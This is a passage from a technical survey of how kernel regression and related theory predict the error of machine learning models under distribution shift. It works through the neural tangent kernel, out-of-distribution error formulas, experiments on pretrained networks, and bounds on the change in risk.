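In these experiments, the examples are the only source of information about the task. A language model can also use instructions, the meanings of words and tasks from its training. Garg and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models did well on some tasks even when the labels in the prompt were random, which no regression on those labels could do. They leave open to what extent language models learn new tasks from examples rather than retrieve familiar ones.

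The thresholds are also hard to apply to models trained on text. Raventós and colleagues could count tasks because each was a single vector, but there is no agreed way to count the tasks in a body of text. They note that such text contains very few examples formatted like in-context learning prompts, whereas the regression transformers trained only on examples in that format.

Longer prompts usually help language models. A study cited by Nguyen and colleagues found this for prompts with many examples, but performance declined on some tasks, including the mathematics benchmark MATH. Concept shift may have caused the decline, but so may length itself, since error in Zhang and colleagues' transformers spiked on prompts longer than those in training, even when the rule did not change.

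## Kernel regression as a predictor of trained networks

The transformers in those experiments learned to perform regression. A very wide network in the kernel regime itself behaves like a regression, so the formulas for linear regression can predict its error, including after a distribution shift.

### From linear regression to the neural tangent kernel

Linear regression can fit a curve if it uses nonlinear features of the input. With x² as a second input, it fits the earlier example y = x² exactly. Let ψ(x) be any fixed list of features. Ridge regression on these features predicts, at a new input x,

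f̂(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + nλI)⁻¹y.

The n × n matrix K holds the inner products ψ(x_i)ᵀψ(x_j) between training inputs, and k(x) holds the inner products between x and each training input. The features affect the prediction only through these inner products. The function K(x, x′) = ψ(x)ᵀψ(x′) is called the kernel, and regression in this form is called kernel regression. With the features x and x², for example, K(1, 2) = 1 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 6. The number of features can be infinite, as long as the kernel has a formula.

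The neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018, turns a network into a kernel in three steps:

1. Give the network its random starting parameters.
2. For an input x, compute the derivative of the output with respect to every parameter. This list of derivatives is the feature vector of x.
3. For two inputs, take the inner product of their feature vectors.

The neural tangent kernel of two inputs is the dot product of the network's gradients with respect to its weights at those inputs. It measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output at the other. For example, suppose a network has a single ReLU unit, f(x) = v·max(0, wx), with starting weights v = 2 and w = 1. For positive inputs x and x′, the derivatives at x are wx = x with respect to v and vx = 2x with respect to w, so the kernel is xx′ + (2x)(2x′) = 5xx′.

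If training moves v to 3, the kernel becomes 10xx′, and regression with the starting kernel no longer describes the network. In the kernel regime, each parameter moves so little that the kernel hardly changes, and kernel regression remains accurate.

### The error formula under shift

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derive the average error of kernel regression when the test inputs come from a different distribution. They start by writing the kernel as

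K(x, x′) = Σ_j η_j φ_j(x)φ_j(x′).

Over the training distribution, each eigenfunction φ_j has a mean square of 1, and the product of any two different eigenfunctions has a mean of zero. The eigenfunctions replace the eigenvectors of linear regression, and the eigenvalues η_j replace the training variances s_j. The true function is a sum of eigenfunctions with coefficients a_j.

The effective regularisation μ solves the same equation as in ridge regression, with η_j in place of s_j. The average fit keeps a fraction k_j = η_j/(η_j + μ) of each coefficient a_j and misses the remainder, m_j = (1 − k_j)a_j.

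The shift enters through the overlap matrix O, whose entry O_jk is the average of φ_j(x)φ_k(x) over the test distribution. Without a shift, O is the identity matrix. In linear regression its diagonal entries are t_j/s_j, the ratios of test to training variance from the trace formula. The result of Canatar and colleagues can then be rearranged as

excess risk = Σ_j Σ_k m_j O_jk m_k + ṽ(σ² + Σ_j m_j²),

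ṽ = (Σ_j O_jj k_j²/n) / (1 − Σ_j k_j²/n).

The double sum is the squared test error of the fit averaged over training sets, and the other term is the variance of the fits across those sets.

For linear features, this is the covariate-shift formula of Patil and colleagues. Their proof matters because Canatar and colleagues use the replica method from statistical physics, which is not fully rigorous. The method requires the average of log Z over training sets, where Z is a sum over all possible coefficient vectors, weighted by how well they fit. Because that average is hard to compute directly, the method computes the average of Z^r for r = 1, 2, 3 and so on, then extends the resulting formula to r = 0 without proving that the extension is valid. The derivation also treats the prediction errors as Gaussian. For kernels on real images, the evidence for the formula is therefore its agreement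 with experiments.

### Why a shift can lower the error

Without label noise, the shift changes the error by Σ_j Σ_k m_j O′_jk m_k, where O′ is a shifted version of the overlap matrix:

O′ = O − cI, with c = (1 − Σ_j O_jj k_j²/n) / (1 − Σ_j k_j²/n).

If O′ has a negative eigenvalue, some true functions become easier to predict after the shift. Suppose there are only two inputs, A and B, which are equally common in training, and swapping them leaves the kernel unchanged. Then one eigenfunction is 1 at both inputs, and the other is 1 at A and −1 at B. If A makes up 80% of the test inputs, the diagonal entries of O remain 1 and the off-diagonal entries become 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. So c = 1, and the eigenvalues of O′ are 0.6 and −0.6.

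If the average fit misses the first coefficient by 0.3 and the second by 0.2, its error is 0.5 at A and 0.1 at B, and the shift towards A raises its mean squared error from 0.13 to 0.20. If the second miss is −0.2 instead, the two errors swap and the same shift lowers the mean squared error to 0.06. The scatter term is the same in every case because the diagonal of O did not change. A negative eigenvalue corresponds to functions that the fit gets wrong mainly where the test distribution puts less weight.

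### Making a forecast and testing it on digits

To forecast the error on real data, Canatar and colleagues treat a fixed pool of labelled examples as the entire population. Each example has a probability of appearing in training and another of appearing at test. The forecast takes six steps:

1. Compute the kernel for every pair of inputs in the pool.
2. Find the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions under the training probabilities.
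3. Project the labels onto the eigenfunctions to get the coefficients a_j.
4. Average the products of eigenfunctions under the test probabilities to get O.
5. Solve for μ, given the number of training samples and the ridge penalty.
6. Put these quantities into the error formula.

The forecast does not require training a network. But its calculation weights the labels by their training probabilities, so for test inputs that never occur in training, it relies on the assumption that the same coefficients still give the right labels.

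Canatar and colleagues tested the procedure on 1,000 MNIST images of the digits 8 and 9, labeled −1 and 1. The network was fully connected, with ReLU activations, a depth of 3 and 2,000 hidden units per layer. They used the formula to create the shifts, adjusting the test probabilities step by step to minimize the predicted error in one case and maximize it in the other. Images with a high probability in one case had a low probability in the other.

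They then ran kernel regression and trained the actual networks. For both shifts, and for no shift, the measured errors closely followed the predicted curves as the number of training samples grew. This is a demanding check in one respect, because optimising a formula tends to find the cases where it is wrong. But the shifts only reweighted the same 1,000 images, so the experiment did not test inputs from outside that pool, such as blurred images, images from a new camera or digits written in a new way.

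The same formula can help choose training data for a fixed test distribution. For 30 training samples, the best training distribution favoured typical-looking digits, close to the centre of their class. Sampling from it lowered the error at that size, but a distribution tuned for a small sample could do worse than uniform sampling with more data.

Canatar and colleagues give a linear example where a mismatch between training and test data helps for a similar reason. The label depends strongly on 40 inputs and weakly on 20 others, which carry only 0.5% of the signal. With 30 noiseless samples and almost no penalty, training on data that vary only in the 40 strong inputs leaves 25% of the signal unexplained at test. Training on data that vary in all 60 inputs leaves 50% unexplained, because the 30 samples are spread over more directions. With 60 samples, the data that vary in all 60 inputs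 give the lower test error, because the narrower data contain no information about the last 0.5% of the signal.

### Features from pretrained networks

Researchers can compute the tangent kernel of a finite-width network. In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) took the derivatives of residual networks with 18 to 101 layers, most of them pretrained on ImageNet, and used them as features for ridge regression. The table gives the classification error of this kernel regression, full fine-tuning, and regression on the last layer's features alone.

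| dataset and network | fine-tuning | tangent kernel | last layer | correlation of forecast with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 4.3% | 6.7% | 14.0% | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100, 34 layers | 15.9% | 19.0% | 33.9% | 0.996 |
| Flowers-102, 50 layers | 5.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% | 0.999 |
| Food-101, 101 layers | 15.3% | 21.3% | 33.7% | 0.979 |

The tangent kernel comes much closer to fine-tuning than the last layer does, so a fixed set of features can reproduce much of what fine-tuning achieves. The kernel is still only an approximation to the fine-tuned network, and a gap of six points remains on Food-101.

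The last column concerns forecasts of the kernel regression's own squared error, over many sample sizes and penalties. Wei and colleagues made them with generalised cross-validation, a method from 1978 that needs only the training data:

predicted test error = training error / (average of λ/(λ + ŝ_i))².

The ŝ_i are the n eigenvalues of the training kernel matrix divided by n. In the theory, the average is close to λ/μ, so the forecast multiplies the training error by (μ/λ)². In the earlier ridge example with λ = 1 and μ = 2.41, a training error of 0.21 gives a predicted test error of 1.21, which matches the exact formula. On the image data, over 90% of the forecasts were within 0.09 of the true error, in both absolute and relative terms.

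Two other forecasts did much worse. One used the length of the fitted coefficient vector, as many classical bounds do, and was negatively correlated with the error on every dataset. The other used the exact ridge formula for a signal with no preferred direction. Its correlation with the error ranged from 0.08 to 0.98, even with the signal and noise levels chosen to fit the observed errors. This is a reason for caution about the theorems on penalties, pooling and width in earlier sections that assume such a signal.

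The direction of the signal also explains why pretraining helps. Wei and colleagues found that pretraining spreads the data over more directions, so the kernel's eigenvalues fall off more slowly than those of an untrained network's kernel. This by itself would raise the error, but much more of the true function lies in the leading directions after pretraining. On CIFAR-100, the error of kernel regression with an untrained 34-layer network fell as n^(−0.014), so ten times as much data removed only about 3% of it. With the pretrained network, the error fell as n^(−0.124), and ten times as much data removed about 25%.

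All these forecasts were for new data from the training distribution. Generalised cross-validation never uses the test inputs, so it gives the same estimate for any test distribution. Canatar and colleagues' procedure does use them, but it also needs the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions for the whole population. Wei and colleagues show that, for kernels with so many features, eigenvalues computed from a sample converge slowly to the population's. The MNIST experiment avoided this problem because its pool of images was the whole population.

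None of the works examined here uses kernel regression to forecast the robustness of a current large model. The closest cases are the small MNIST networks, which were tested under an artificial shift, and the pretrained residual networks, which were tested with no shift. A forecast for a large language model would need derivatives with respect to billions of parameters, a sample large enough to estimate the eigenfunctions accurately, and a description of the test distribution. The model's features would also need to stay nearly fixed during the training that the forecast covers.

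### When training changes the features

*Features are fate* (Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff, 2024) shows that a fixed-kernel prediction can be far off when training changes the features. It studies a linear network with two or more layers, pretrained on unlimited data whose labels are βᵀx plus noise. If the starting weights are very small, training reduces all of the hidden features, which could initially represent any linear function, to multiples of βᵀx. The trained features can therefore represent only multiples of that function.

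The network then faces a new task with coefficients β₀, while the inputs keep the same distribution. Both vectors have length 1, and the angle between them is θ. If only the output layer is retrained, on n new samples, the expected excess risk is

sin²θ + (σ² + sin²θ)/(n − 2).

The fit estimates only one number, so noise adds very little error. But an error of sin²θ remains however much new data there is, because the features contain nothing perpendicular to β. A ridge penalty only increases the error.

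If training continues in all layers, the error has the same formula as plain linear regression with gradient descent started from β instead of zero. When there are fewer samples than inputs, this fine-tuning has a lower error than training from scratch if the angle θ is below 60 degrees, the same angle at which extra data started to hurt under concept shift. The table gives the excess risk for σ² = 0.04 and many inputs, on a scale where always predicting zero gives 1.

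| samples per input | from scratch | output layer only, 30° | all layers, 30° | output layer only, 75° | all layers, 75° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

A forecast from the network's starting kernel would miss the error floor in the output-layer columns. If the network is very wide, regression with its starting kernel amounts to regression on the raw inputs, whose error goes to zero with enough data.

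Such a forecast can also be too pessimistic. Suppose the rule stays the same, there are half as many noiseless samples as inputs, and the test variance doubles in every direction except along β. The error of regression on the raw inputs then rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A network whose only feature is βᵀx does not use those other directions, so the shift does not affect it. In this model, feature learning protects against a covariate shift but makes a concept shift harder to recover from, and the starting kernel predicts neither effect.

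Tahir and colleagues found a similar pattern in ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units. The first task was to imitate a smaller network with some of its units removed, and the second was to imitate it with all its units. After the first task, the kernel of the trained network's hidden features was nearly indistinguishable from the kernel of the units it had imitated. When those features were frozen, the part of the second task that they could not represent set a minimum error. Tahir and colleagues used this minimum and a curve fitted to the errors of networks trained from scratch to predict how much new data would make pretraining a disadvantage. The predictions were accurate for large samples.

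Kernel regression can still work after feature learning if it uses the kernel of the *trained* network, as Wei and colleagues did. But that kernel is available only after pretraining, and fine-tuning can make it outdated by distorting the features. Linear forecasts also have trouble with data that have few input dimensions. In the benign-overfitting experiments, networks followed the linear interpolator only when they had many input dimensions.

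### Bounding the change in risk instead

Two papers from 2026 bound the error using quantities that are easier to measure, rather than computing it exactly. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) considers a hospital that replaces its diagnostic model with one trained on scans from another hospital's newer machines. The relation between scan and diagnosis is the same at both hospitals, and the paper bounds how much the replacement changes the error on the first hospital's patients. This differs from asking how well one fixed model performs on new data, though the bound includes a term for that.

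The bound adds four quantities: the old model's gap between training and true error, the new model's gap, the difference between their training errors, and a penalty for the shift. The penalty multiplies the new model's sensitivity to its input by the Wasserstein distance between the two input distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that inputs from one distribution must be moved to turn it into the other. Anjidani and colleagues estimate the sensitivity from a high percentile of the loss's gradients, so the computed number is not a guaranteed bound.

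They check the bound on ridge regression, shifting the mean of the inputs by a small distance. The penalty grows in proportion to this distance. They report that the true change in error does too, and conclude that the bound scales correctly. But they also find that the fitted coefficients change only in proportion to the *square* of the distance, and the error on the original data cannot change faster than that. With one input, a true coefficient of 1 and λ = 1, moving the mean by 0.1 reduces the error by 0.0025, and moving it by 0.2 reduces it by 0.0097, about four times as much. A bound on the absolute change does not distinguish these reductions from increases.

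A simplified score ranked real updates well. Anjidani and colleagues trained a model on DomainNet photographs and fine-tuned 20 candidate replacements on sketches. The score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the increase in error on photographs, and at one threshold it separated harmful updates from harmless ones perfectly. The models' average confidence, a much simpler measure, did almost as well, with a correlation of magnitude 0.87 and near-perfect separation. Any score based on distances between datasets calls for caution, however. Tahir and colleagues prove that such distances, including Wasserstein's, need not track how well a model transfers, because transfer depends on the model's features.

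Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, drop probability altogether. They object that nobody can verify whether data come from a fixed distribution, so calling a failure "out-of-distribution" explains little. Their bound compares two concrete datasets. For the minimum-norm interpolator of the old data, with linear features or any kernel,

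mean squared error on the new data ≤ D² · (‖f_both‖² − ‖f_old‖²).

Here f_old is the smallest function that fits the old data, and f_both is the smallest that fits both the old and new data. D measures how far the new inputs lie outside the region that the old ones determine. For a single new input, D is the distance from its feature vector to the span of the old feature vectors.

The earlier example of an exact fit that fails had one training input, (1, 2), with label 5 and fitted weights (1, 2). The new input (2, −1) is perpendicular to the training input, so D² is its full squared length, 5. The weights that fit both points are (3, 1), with squared length 10, compared with 5 for the original weights. The bound is 5 × (10 − 5) = 25, which equals the squared error of predicting 0 when the label is 5. For the new input (2, 1), most of which lies along the training input, D² is 1.8 and the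 bound is 9, which also equals the squared error. The bound always equals the squared error when there is only one new point.

The kernel matrix of the old and new inputs determines D without any labels, so a user could compute D before relying on a model's predictions. The other factor in the bound depends on the new labels, so a user without them must assume a limit on the size of the true function. With the image kernels that Wei and colleagues studied, the size of the fitted function kept growing so fast with more data that they treat the size of the true function as effectively infinite. In that case, any limit large enough to be safe would make the bound too loose to use.
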